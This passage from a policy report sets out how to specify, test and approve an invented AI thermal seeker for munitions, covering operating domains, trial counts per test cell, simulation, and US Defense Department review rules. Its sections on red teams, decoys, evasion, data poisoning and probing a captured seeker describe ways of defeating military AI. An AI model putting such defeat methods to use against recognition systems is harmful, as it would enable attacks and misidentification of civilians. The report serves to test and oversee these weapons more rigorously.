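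Kaakai and colleagues also write separate domains for the aircraft, for the component that contains a learned model, and for the model alone. In their example, the component has to handle take-offs from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet. The model covers only take-offs from sea level upwards, because there is too little data from lower airfields, and the rest of the component has to handle those. Separate domains for weapons would prevent the common confusion of calling a munition "all-weather" because its airframe can fly through rain, when the recognition model in its seeker may be useless in the same rain.

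They also mark combinations that can't occur, such as an aircraft standing at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. Geometry also rules out some combinations for a munition. Its height above a target is the range multiplied by the sine of the look-down angle, so looking down at 40 degrees from 3 km away requires a height of about 1.9 km. If the munition never flies above 1.5 km, its developers could delete that combination from the specification.

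### Limits that somebody can check

ISO calls for attributes to be defined so that the automated system can tell whether it is still inside its domain. For a weapon, only some attributes can meet this requirement. The munition can measure its range and look-down angle in flight, and a planner can read ground cover from recent imagery. Concealment is much harder, because the software would have to recognise a tank before it could measure that a third of it was under a net.

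Since nobody can enforce a limit on concealment, the options are to require the model to perform across every plausible level of it, or to limit something related that a person can check. For example, a planner who can't tell how much of a vehicle is hidden can still confine attacks to open fields, where there is less to hide behind. This substitute is imperfect because crews carry camouflage nets, and it excludes a lot of terrain from the weapon's domain.

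Some checks also rest on poor information. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO standard for modelling whether vehicles can cross terrain, in which each value can carry its uncertainty and a label such as "measured", "inferred" or "notional". A weapon's specification could use the same labels, because last week's satellite images and a ten-year-old land-use map don't deserve equal trust, even if both support an entry of "farmland".

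Both British and international standards give all attributes equal importance, at least at the top level. This seems wrong for a weapon, where mistaking a harmless object for a target does more harm than missing a target. Conditions that make harmless objects look like targets should get finer categories and more testing, even if they are rare.

### How finely to divide each condition

Broad categories can hide bad results. Suppose the example seeker is right 97% of the time between 2 and 3 km and 83% of the time between 3 and 4 km. If a single category covered both ranges, with equal numbers of images from each, the seeker would score 90% and pass. The specification would permit attacks at 3.5 km, where the seeker is well below its standard.

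Narrow categories avoid this, but they increase the number of combinations. Five attributes with three values each make 243 combinations, and five values each would make 3,125. Categories are also useless outside the test range if planners can't reliably tell them apart, as might happen with 60% and 65% concealment.

The best boundaries are where the model's performance changes and where a person or instrument can tell one side from the other. Developers can't know where performance changes until they have run some tests, so the first draft has to be provisional. ISO expects developers to add or remove conditions from an ODD as development continues. A developer who redraws a category after seeing the results may be tempted to include only the conditions where the model succeeded, so new boundaries need new test images.

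### Conditions an enemy controls

An enemy can deliberately change the conditions a targeting model faces by making smoke, hanging nets, building decoys, jamming signals or parking beside a school, whereas nobody makes fog to stop an automated car. An enemy can also affect the attacker's viewing angle without altering the target. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes how, during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, air defences forced aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate.

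An adversary can make a rare condition common, which weakens any argument for excluding a condition because it is rare. A car maker can consult weather records, find that dense fog is rare on a route and accept the loss of service. Decoys may be rare in the first week of a war but common in the fourth, because the weapon worked in the first. Khlaaf distinguishes safety engineering, which tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings, from security engineering, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. A weapon needs both, but the ODD grew out of safety work, which helps to explain why the road template has little on adversaries.

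Excluding a condition that the enemy controls has a drawback even when the exclusion works, because the enemy can create that condition to prevent an attack. If the seeker may not attack through smoke, a crew with smoke grenades can stop the attack. That may be acceptable, since the weapon only fails to attack. Excluding decoys may not work at all, because the seeker may confidently classify a decoy as a tank, and then the exclusion never takes effect. The specification should therefore list decoys among the objects that the seeker will encounter. If the developers can't train the seeker to reject good decoys, the expected waste of munitions becomes part of the weapon's known performance. Civilian vehicles that look like targets need the same treatment, with far less tolerance for failure.

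Keeping the specification secret helps somewhat, because an enemy who obtained it would have a list of ways to defeat the weapon. But soldiers under attack will also notice which vehicles survive, so a developer shouldn't assume the limits will stay secret for long.

### Listing the unforeseen

Chadwick and colleagues, most of them at US Navy laboratories, have tried to classify military surprises in advance. They apply a hierarchy of novelty from a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its eight levels are objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In their scenario, an AI-controlled fighter aircraft attacks an ammunition store near two anti-aircraft missile launchers. When the missiles' range increases, the software does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down.

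Several of their other surprises concern a recognition model more directly: a civilian town appears near the target, a launcher turns out to be a decoy, or a sensor breaks. They distinguish a broken sensor that sends nothing from one that sends false data, which is useful for a seeker because a blank picture is much easier to notice than a wrong one. They also vary the size of a change, drawing the missile's range from distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km for easy, medium and hard tests.

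The hierarchy is useful as a set of prompts, because a developer who goes through its eight levels will probably think of conditions that a weather-and-terrain list would miss. It doesn't define where a weapon may be used, and Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily cover every novelty. Every surprise in a programmed test is also new only to the software, since somebody had to think of it first.

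Kaakai and colleagues explain why this problem has no complete solution. They use "novelty" for data that lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the ODD had one more parameter. Their take-off model uses only altitude and airspeed. On an unusually warm day, it can receive an ordinary-looking pair of values even though the temperature has changed the correct response. Monitoring may not detect such a case, because developers who knew which feature to watch would have made it a parameter.

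A thermal seeker could easily have a gap like this. Suppose its developers collected every image in dry weather. An hour after a storm, the air is clear, the ground is farmland and the range is short, so every listed attribute has a permitted value. But the tank is soaked and cool, and its heat pattern isn't in the training data. Developers can add "hours since rain" as an attribute once someone notices the failure. Until then, the restrictive default doesn't help, because it can exclude an unlisted condition only if somebody recognises that the condition is present.

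Felske and colleagues treat an ODD as verified when no one can identify another scenario that would change it. That is a reasonable stopping point, but it depends on how inventive and varied the scenario writers are. People with professional experience of hiding vehicles from aircraft would be valuable additions. ISO, by contrast, accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the place where a system operates. Developers should list the kinds of surprise they can think of, but they can't show that the list is complete.

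### A specification for the example seeker

The page below shows how these choices might look in practice. Like the seeker itself, it is invented.

The seeker classifies vehicles in thermal images as tanks, infantry fighting vehicles or self-propelled guns. An attached list names the models and variants of each type. Anything this page does not mention is outside the domain.

| Attribute | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Who can check it |
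|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range to target | 0.5 to 2 km | 2 to 3 km | 3 to 4 km | Munition, in flight |
| Look-down angle | 10 to 25 degrees | 25 to 40 degrees | 40 to 60 degrees | Munition, in flight |
| Ground cover (temperate regions) | Farmland, bare or stubble | Farmland, standing crops | Scrub | Planner, from imagery less than a week old |
| Visibility (share of thermal signal surviving 1 km of air) | Clear, 80% or more | Light haze, 65% to 80% | Heavy haze, 50% to 65% | Planner, from local measurements |
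| Concealment (share of the vehicle's outline hidden) | Under 10% | 10% to 30% | 30% to 50% | Nobody |

- We do not allow snow, whether falling or on the ground.
- We do not allow fog, which includes any mist or haze that passes less than 50% of the thermal signal per kilometre.
- We allow day and night, including dawn and dusk.
- The seeker must reject tractors, lorries, buses, other civilian vehicles, people, decoys and burnt-out wrecks.
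- Tests must vary engine temperature, wetness, turret direction, open hatches, added equipment and battle damage, because nobody can check these before an attack.
- The camera must pass a self-test, with a clean lens, before launch.

The page bans snow and fog explicitly because the restrictive default might not clearly exclude them. A snowy field is still farmland, and damp haze can thicken into fog without a clear dividing line. Rain, smoke, forest and towns are excluded because the page doesn't list them. Leaving out smoke gives the enemy an easy defence, and the developers might try to include it in a later version. The munition can climb to 3.5 km, so every combination of range and angle is possible.

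Testing may rule out some of the specified conditions, as it did with scrub and with haze beyond 2 km, and some exclusions are easier to enforce than others. If the seeker fails between 3 and 4 km, the munition can hold its attack until it is closer. If the seeker fails on vehicles that are 30% to 50% hidden, nobody can enforce a limit on concealment. The developers would have to improve the model, identify the kinds of errors and accept them, or confine the weapon to bare fields, which would exclude the standing crops and scrub where an enemy crew is most likely to hide.

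## Testing enough to draw the boundary

The example seeker's specification has five attributes with three values each, which makes 243 test cells. Testers have to find out which cells belong in the validity envelope. Showing a low error rate in every cell would take more than 70,000 trials, so in practice they test some cells and infer the results for others. How far the envelope can be trusted depends largely on how well they justify that inference. US guidance calls for evidence across the full range of conditions but doesn't specify a number of trials. The Pentagon office that oversees such tests has lost well over half of its civilian posts since May 2025.

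### How many trials a cell needs

Testers need a performance standard before they can count results. The seeker's standard of 90% correct classification isn't enough for a weapon, because a seeker that labels one tractor in ten as a tank could still meet it. So the seeker must also keep its misidentification rate, the share of harmless objects it labels as targets, below 1%.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns testers about choosing the wrong measure. Its example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. The guidebook also cautions against scores that weight missed targets and false alarms equally, since few commanders regard the two as equally bad.

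Suppose the seeker's true misidentification rate is $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a number of trials that a seeker with a 1% rate would survive no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If a seeker completes 299 trials without an error, the test shows, at 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the chance that this particular seeker is good enough. A seeker with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass by luck in about 1 in 20 tests.

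Running 299 trials in each of the 243 cells comes to 72,657 trials. A test team running 20 a day, every day, would need almost ten years. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 12 cells would pass by chance.

The test is also hard on good seekers. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finishing 299 trials without an error. Testers can be fairer by allowing a few errors, but then they need many more trials. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a system whose true failure rate $p$ is about half the permitted rate $p_0$:

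$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s + b\,s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s^2 = p(1-p), \quad s_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Both $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The value of $a$ depends on how much risk testers will accept of rejecting a good system, and $b$ on how much they will accept of passing a bad one. With both risks at 5%, $a$ and $b$ are each 1.645, and the seeker needs about 3,129 trials per cell, or roughly 760,000 in all. Testing with 299 trials per cell is therefore a minimum, and it suits a seeker that is far better than its standard. Even a seeker with a true rate of 0.1% would fail that test in about a quarter of the cells.

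### Why one pooled test is not enough

To save effort, a tester might run 299 trials across the whole specification, drawing a cell at random for each one. If no errors occur, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average misidentification rate across the cells is below 1%. The tester can't use that average to draw a boundary, because it doesn't show which cells are good and which are bad.

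The chance that 299 random draws never land on a given cell is

$$\left(\frac{242}{243}\right)^{299} \approx 0.29$$

A cell in which the seeker misidentifies every harmless object has about a 29% chance of never showing an error. Measuring the average error rate more precisely wouldn't solve this, because two cells that always fail add only 0.82 percentage points to it, and the seeker could fail in both and still meet the standard. Giving every cell at least one trial would catch a cell that always fails, but a cell that fails 30% of the time would still pass a single trial 70% of the time.

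Wiesbrock describes the same problem in a system that detects people on railway tracks and may miss no more than one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, the system could miss one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million and still roughly meet the requirement on average. Wiesbrock therefore requires proof that the system meets the requirement for each group separately.

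A single test cell can also contain groups that get too few trials of their own. If one in ten of the harmless objects in a cell is a bus, then about 30 of the 299 trials involve buses. Thirty trials without an error show only that the seeker misidentifies fewer than about 10% of buses. A commander who cares especially about buses needs 299 trials with buses.

### Covering every pair of conditions

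Software testers have long used combinatorial testing to cope with too many combinations. In its most common form, they choose a small set of cells in which every pair of values appears together at least once. For the example seeker, eleven cells are enough:

| Cell | Range | Look-down angle | Ground cover | Visibility | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 2 km | 10 to 25° | Bare or stubble | Clear | Under 10% |
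| 2 | 0.5 to 2 km | 25 to 40° | Standing crops | Light haze | 30% to 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 4 km | 10 to 25° | Standing crops | Light haze | 10% to 30% |
| 4 | 2 to 3 km | 40 to 60° | Bare or stubble | Light haze | 10% to 30% |
| 5 | 2 to 3 km | 25 to 40° | Scrub | Clear | 10% to 30% |
| 6 | 2 to 3 km | 25 to 40° | Standing crops | Heavy haze | Under 10% |
| 7 | 0.5 to 2 km | 40 to 60° | Scrub | Heavy haze | 10% to 30% |
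| 8 | 2 to 3 km | 10 to 25° | Scrub | Heavy haze | 30% to 50% |
| 9 | 3 to 4 km | 25 to 40° | Bare or stubble | Heavy haze | 30% to 50% |
| 10 | 3 to 4 km | 40 to 60° | Standing crops | Clear | 30% to 50% |
| 11 | 3 to 4 km | 40 to 60° | Scrub | Light haze | Under 10% |

Testing these eleven cells takes 3,289 trials and leaves 232 cells untested. It would reveal a failure that depends on two conditions, such as long range and heavy haze, but could miss one that needs three. Suppose the seeker fails only when it looks at standing crops from beyond 3 km in heavy haze. Each pair of those conditions appears somewhere in the table, but the three never appear together, so every trial could succeed. The eleven cells cover 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three values, and 33 cells can cover all 270.

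| Test plan | Trials | Cells with their own proof | Cells without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 72,657 | 243 | 0 |
| Every combination of three values | 9,867 | 33 | 210 |
| Every pair of values | 3,289 | 11 | 232 |
| One pooled random test | 299 | 0 | 243 |

Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing ignores how often each condition occurs, so its score doesn't predict performance in use. This is right about the score, since an average over these eleven cells would give heavy haze about a third of the weight whether the weapon is going to a foggy coast or a dry plain. The objection is weaker when the method is used to find bad cells, because a tester looking for a boundary has to test rare conditions as well as common ones.

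DoDM 5000.101, the manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024), names combinatorial testing as one method testers can use. Its glossary describes the technique as testing all possible interactions of the inputs. A plan that covers only pairs of conditions falls well short of that, so a test report should state how many conditions the testers combined at a time.

### Sampling conditions by how often they occur

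Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistic ODD, which attaches a probability to each combination of conditions. The modeller states how common each value is on its own and describes the main dependencies, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. This saves the modeller from writing 243 probabilities by hand, or far more for a realistic domain. For the seeker, one dependency would be that vehicles in standing crops are more often partly hidden than vehicles on bare ground.

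Testers can then draw random test cases from the model, or reweight older results to match it. Wiesbrock also suggests dividing conditions until all samples within a class have about the same failure rate. This criterion is a useful test of the seeker's categories, although Wiesbrock concedes that modellers can hardly meet it systematically.

The method was built for civilian systems such as automatic trains, where an operator can count signals and look up the weather. Nobody has comparable data on where a future enemy will place its tanks, and the enemy can change where it places them. Expected frequencies are therefore a poor basis for deciding which cells to leave out.

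The seeker's specification requires tests to vary engine temperature, wetness, turret direction and several other conditions that nobody can check before an attack. If all 299 trials in a cell use dry vehicles with warm engines, the result covers only such vehicles. Within a cell, testers should therefore choose a mix of these conditions, draw each trial from it at random, and publish the mix with the result.

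### Predicting the results in untested cells

Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, describe an ATR performance model as one that takes in operating conditions, rather than sensor data, and gives the probability of each report that the ATR might make. Some of those conditions are explicit, such as the range category, and others are latent, such as the temperature of an engine that nobody measured. In symbols, with $x$ for the explicit conditions and $h$ for the latent ones,

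$$P(\text{report} \mid x) = \sum_h P(\text{report} \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

The simplest performance model is a look-up table of test results, which has nothing to offer for an untested cell. A formula can fill the gaps. One common choice assumes that each condition makes its own contribution to the odds of an error, whatever the other conditions are:

$$\ln\frac{e}{1-e} = b_0 + b_{\text{range}} + b_{\text{angle}} + b_{\text{ground}} + b_{\text{visibility}} + b_{\text{concealment}}$$

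Here $e$ is the error rate in a cell. The formula has eleven unknown numbers: a baseline and two for each of the five attributes. The pairwise plan also has eleven cells, so the formula can match their error rates exactly even if its assumption is wrong. Detecting that mistake requires more cells, so testers should choose perhaps 20 others at random and record the error rates the formula predicts for them before testing them.

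The assumption can be wrong. In the radar tests by Novak and colleagues, coarser images greatly increased false labels for the Humvee but barely increased them for the M35 truck. Fitting the formula also requires errors, and a very good seeker may make none in the tested cells. Testers would then have to model something else, such as the seeker's confidence scores.

Testers can also treat a pass in a hard cell as evidence that the seeker would pass in easier ones. Difficulty rises, at least roughly, with range, haze and concealment, so each of the specification's nine combinations of look-down angle and ground cover has one hardest cell, with the longest range, thickest haze and heaviest concealment. If the seeker passed in all nine of these cells, 2,691 trials could support the whole specification. But these are the cells where it is most likely to fail, and a shorter range isn't always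 easier, because at 500 metres a vehicle may fill much more of the picture than it did in any training image.

A cautious rule would admit an untested cell only if the cells around it passed and the performance model had correctly predicted results elsewhere. It would never admit a cell beyond the last tested value of any condition. DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests asking whether performance declines gradually or collapses at the boundary, and where each happens. The answer shows where extra trials would be most useful.

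For the example seeker, a sensible plan has two stages. The testers first run ten trials in every cell, 2,430 in all. If the seeker fails 40% of the time in a cell, ten trials have a 99% chance of showing at least one error. Suppose this screening and the 90% standard leave the envelope from the first table about the seeker, which covers only farmland, out to 3 km in clear air and 2 km in haze. That envelope contains 72 cells, counting every look-down angle and level of concealment. The testers then run 299 new trials in each, or 21,528 in all. They can't reuse the screening trials, because they chose the 72 cells partly for their good results in those trials.

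This comes to 23,958 trials, a third of the full number, and no cell in the envelope depends on a prediction. But if the seeker fails at one level of concealment, the testers also have to remove the cells for the other two levels, because nobody can enforce a limit on concealment. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar progression, from small, focused experiments to realistic operational tests.

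Testers should mark any cells they admit by prediction. In 1997, Ross and colleagues proposed separate measures of accuracy, extensibility and robustness so that readers would consider how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions the designers modelled. Showing tested and predicted cells in different colours would serve the same purpose for whoever later approves the weapon.

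### What counts as one trial

The figure of 299 assumes independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Frames from a single flight aren't independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 299 frames in about ten seconds, but they all show the same tractor, with the same engine temperature, on the same patch of ground. If the seeker mistakes the tractor for a tank in the first frame, it will probably do so in most of the others.

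Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If testers collect $n$ frames in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results in one group are, then the frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With $\rho = 0$ the frames are unrelated, and with $\rho = 1$ every frame in a flight gives the same result. Ten flights with 300 frames each produce 3,000 frames. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 20 trials, which isn't close to 299.

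More flights help only if the object, place and day also vary. A team that makes 299 flights over the same tractor learns little about other vehicles. Flights on the same day share the weather, and vehicles at the same test range share the soil. A good trial is one approach to one object, ending in one decision, with the object, place and day newly sampled as far as the budget allows. Testers can save flying time by laying out many vehicles and carrying the seeker over them on an aircraft, but they should then use the formula to reduce the number of trials they count.

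The performance standard should use the same unit. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to limit failures to one in a thousand hours, the loosest target in the aviation standards he compared. A misidentification rate below 1% per frame could still produce several wrong labels during one approach. If the seeker can attack after any single frame, testers should count an approach as a failure when the classifier mislabels even one frame.

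### What simulation can replace

Simulation is attractive because live trials are expensive. DoD's autonomy guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter and threats can combine in billions to trillions of ways, and suggests that fast simulations can examine an autonomous system's functions over trillions of scenarios, far more than anyone could test with real aircraft.

Simulation is well suited to some tasks, such as running the munition's flight path and decision rules many times without risk. Testers can also change one condition while holding everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible outdoors. They can screen all 243 cells for likely problems before booking a test range. The DoD manual calls for using simulation to cover infrequent and dangerous conditions and to explore failures safely.

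Simulation is much weaker evidence that a recognition model will work on real images. The radar networks that Rainey and colleagues trained on clean simulated images did little better than guessing on real ones. A tester is instead worried that a model will do well in simulated tests and badly on real images, but in both cases the model may respond to details that the simulation gets wrong. A simulation also can't include a condition that its designers didn't think of.

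A simple inequality shows how much live testing remains. If the testers recreate each real scene in the simulator and run the seeker on both versions, then

$$\text{real error rate} \le \text{simulated error rate} + \text{disagreement rate}$$

where the disagreement rate is the share of scenes in which the seeker gives different answers to the two versions. A million simulated trials could make the first term on the right tiny. Only real scenes can bound the second, and showing that it is below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 matched pairs without a disagreement. For a single cell, this saves nothing.

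Testers need fewer pairs if they assume that the simulator is equally faithful in several cells, because one set can then serve them all. This assumption may be reasonable for neighbouring ranges in clear air. It is harder to defend for both bare soil and standing crops, because the simulator has to draw a completely different background for each.

The US DoD manual allows simulation to complement live data, but leaves to judgement what share of the evidence may be simulated. It requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment. DoD's guidebook adds that synthetic data may need more testing than data from the physical world, because someone has to show that the synthetic data represent that world adequately.

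### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An average over random trials may not predict the seeker's error rate in a war, because an enemy can make a rare condition common. Let $e_c$ be the error rate in cell $c$, and let $w_c$ be the share of attacks in that cell. The expected error rate is $\sum_c w_c e_c$ if the enemy does not adapt to the weapon, but the largest $e_c$ if the enemy can choose the cell. Testers should therefore judge the seeker by its worst cell across the conditions that an enemy controls, such as concealment, and average only over the weather.

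Random trials are also unlikely to include a clever trick, so testers need a red team, a group that plays the enemy. They could give it a working seeker, nets, heaters, scrap vehicles and a few weeks, and let it see each result before the next attempt. The team should try to hide tanks and also to make harmless objects look like tanks, since an enemy might want to make the attacker waste munitions or to provoke an attack on civilians. When a trick works, the testers can hold it fixed and run ordinary random trials to measure how often it works.

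If the red team fails 299 times, that doesn't show a real enemy would succeed less than 1% of the time, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what enemies will think of. It is more informative to record what the team knew, what it spent and how long it took to find something that worked. Keeping its tricks from the developers also matters, because they could otherwise train the seeker to resist only those tricks.

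For live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems, the DoD manual requires several forms of attack on the AI itself. These include evasion (deceiving the system), data poisoning (corrupting the data that developers use), and interrogation (probing the system to learn about it). An enemy who captured a seeker could interrogate it by showing it decoys until one worked. The manual also tells planners to identify which performance measures testers must re-evaluate as the threat changes. It doesn't specify how skilled the attackers should be or how long they should have.

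### Current US test guidance

DoDM 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack and how much damage it does. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the seeker does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature.

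Its strongest requirement is that testers hold an independent dataset, which shares no items with the developers' data and which testers may not show to the developers. The dataset must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in training. Developers must give testers their training data and the technical details of their models. Contracts should secure that access because, as DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems acknowledges, the government sometimes can't query a supplier's model on its own.

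Several other provisions in the DoD manual correspond to publicly documented failures. The manual notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, as Rainey and colleagues found. It calls for testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a weapon's computer, and to test the model with the rest of the system. Testers must also define the full range of operating conditions and explain why the evidence supports the system's performance across it, which amounts to justifying what this report calls a validity envelope.

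The manual sets no maximum error rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials, which is understandable because its rules cover everything from drones to software for analysts. But a programme could therefore satisfy much of the text with a pooled test of 299 trials, unless a reviewer asks about individual cells. The manual does suggest measuring how varied the test data are and whether they include the combinations of features found in operations, and a good reviewer could use those measures to object to the pooled test.

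The two 2025 guidebooks give nonbinding advice on developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. The February guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. The September guidebook defines adequate coverage as thorough sampling across the conditions in which the system should work. Neither statement sets a numerical target, so the people who plan and review each test have to choose one.

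### The Pentagon's test office

The most important outside reviewer is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The military services run their own operational tests, and the office reviews the plans and results for major programmes. It also decides on exceptions to DoDM 5000.101 for programmes on its oversight list.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end contractor support within a week. According to the order, DoD's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according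 to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the cuts had left the testing office less able to oversee tests. Staff said they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor support stopped.

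The office has since recovered slightly. GAO's figures for the office's branches add up to 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to the field. The office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

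None of these figures is specific to AI-enabled weapons, and the services' own testers can still run good trials. But a weak sampling plan is easy to miss, because a pooled score with no errors looks excellent until somebody checks how many trials took place in each cell, and the test office now has fewer people to do that. Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) states that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

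## Approving the envelope and deciding when approval lapses

After testing, the example seeker has an envelope of 72 cells, all on farmland. Someone now has to decide whether troops may use the weapon, and whether that approval still holds a year later, after the developers have retrained the network and the enemy has bought new camouflage. US policy requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though it exempts many weapons that use the same kind of recognition software. A modified version needs new approval if it differs "substantially" from the old one, but the policy doesn't define that word. How long an approval lasts therefore depends largely on how precisely the officials wrote down what they approved.

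### Which weapons need senior approval

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon both before development and before fielding. Two of them are always the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

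A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this review. The example seeker could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If an operator launches it at a column of tanks they have selected, it is semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it likely that only those tanks will be in view when the seeker starts looking. If the operator sends it to search ten square kilometres for any tank, it is autonomous because, under the directive, a type of tank is not a specific group.

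The network makes the same errors whether or not an operator has first identified the target column. A seeker that confuses buses with fighting vehicles could reach troops without senior review if its developers intend it only for columns an operator has identified. Skipping the review makes some sense because the operator has already checked the column, but the seeker may still choose a lorry driving beside it.

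The Department of Defense also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target equipment rather than people. It exempts similar weapons that protect drones, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. All these weapons still have to pass realistic tests, because the directive's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

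The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it may not apply to software that only suggests targets to an analyst. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Maven's trouble with snow is a good reason to take this proposal seriously, though adopting it would greatly increase the number of systems to review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead.

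### What the reviewers check

Several of the directive's requirements amount to an operational design domain, though it doesn't use the term. Before development, the officials verify that the design keeps engagements within a period, an area and other environmental limits that match what the commander and operator intended. They also verify that it accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they need a legal review and test results from realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions.

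The evidence has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon for use near towns should face a stricter test than one for use at sea. But the Department of Defense sets no error rate. It lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" among the research priorities that the under secretary for research oversees. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves the three officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

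They could approve the seeker without signing a list of the conditions in which it passed. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would come closer to requiring one. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to document the intended missions, environments and targets, along with known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. The bill would also cover AI that recommends targets for lethal operations, including software like Maven.

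### What "substantially" leaves open

A modified autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, intended missions, intended environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. The difference must be large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". These triggers are sensible, and most failures in the public record involve at least one of them.

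The qualifying phrase helps only if the approval has a clear scope. Approving the seeker for "snow-free temperate farmland, in clear air or haze" plainly excludes a winter campaign, while approving it for "ground combat in Europe" covers snow, forests and towns, whatever the tests showed.

The rule, taken literally, also covers only weapons that somebody has modified. If the enemy begins to use heated decoys against an unchanged seeker, the monitoring rules call for more testing where needed, but they don't explicitly send the weapon back to the three officials. An approval could close this gap by listing the countermeasures used in testing and lapsing when a serious new one appears.

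It is also unclear who would notice a substantial change. Under the Department of Defense directive, the service that owns the weapon submits it for review. If the service asks, a working group of Pentagon offices advises on whether a review is necessary. The Pentagon must document why a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't require anyone to document a decision that a change was minor. Outsiders can learn little from past cases. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

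Retraining is probably the hardest case. The developers change only the network's weights, not the code, so they could plausibly describe the algorithm as unchanged. Yet Rainey and colleagues showed that networks with the same design and training images can differ widely in unfamiliar conditions. The directive does require software tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work, with special attention to new operating states such as an added attack mode. Retraining a seeker adds no new states, but it may change the seeker's outputs in every cell.

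The officials could decide in advance that any change to the weights creates a new version, which must pass the same 299 trials in each of the 72 cells. Flying those trials again at 20 a day would take almost three years. Testers could instead replay recordings of the original trials, as long as the developers never see the recordings.

Replays are cheap enough that a developer might keep submitting versions until one passes. Suppose each version has a true misidentification rate of 1% in one particular cell, and therefore about a 5% chance of passing there by luck. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

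$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The approval should limit the number of attempts or require new recordings after a failure. Old recordings can't show how the new version handles a vehicle that entered service last month.

### Monitoring a weapon in service

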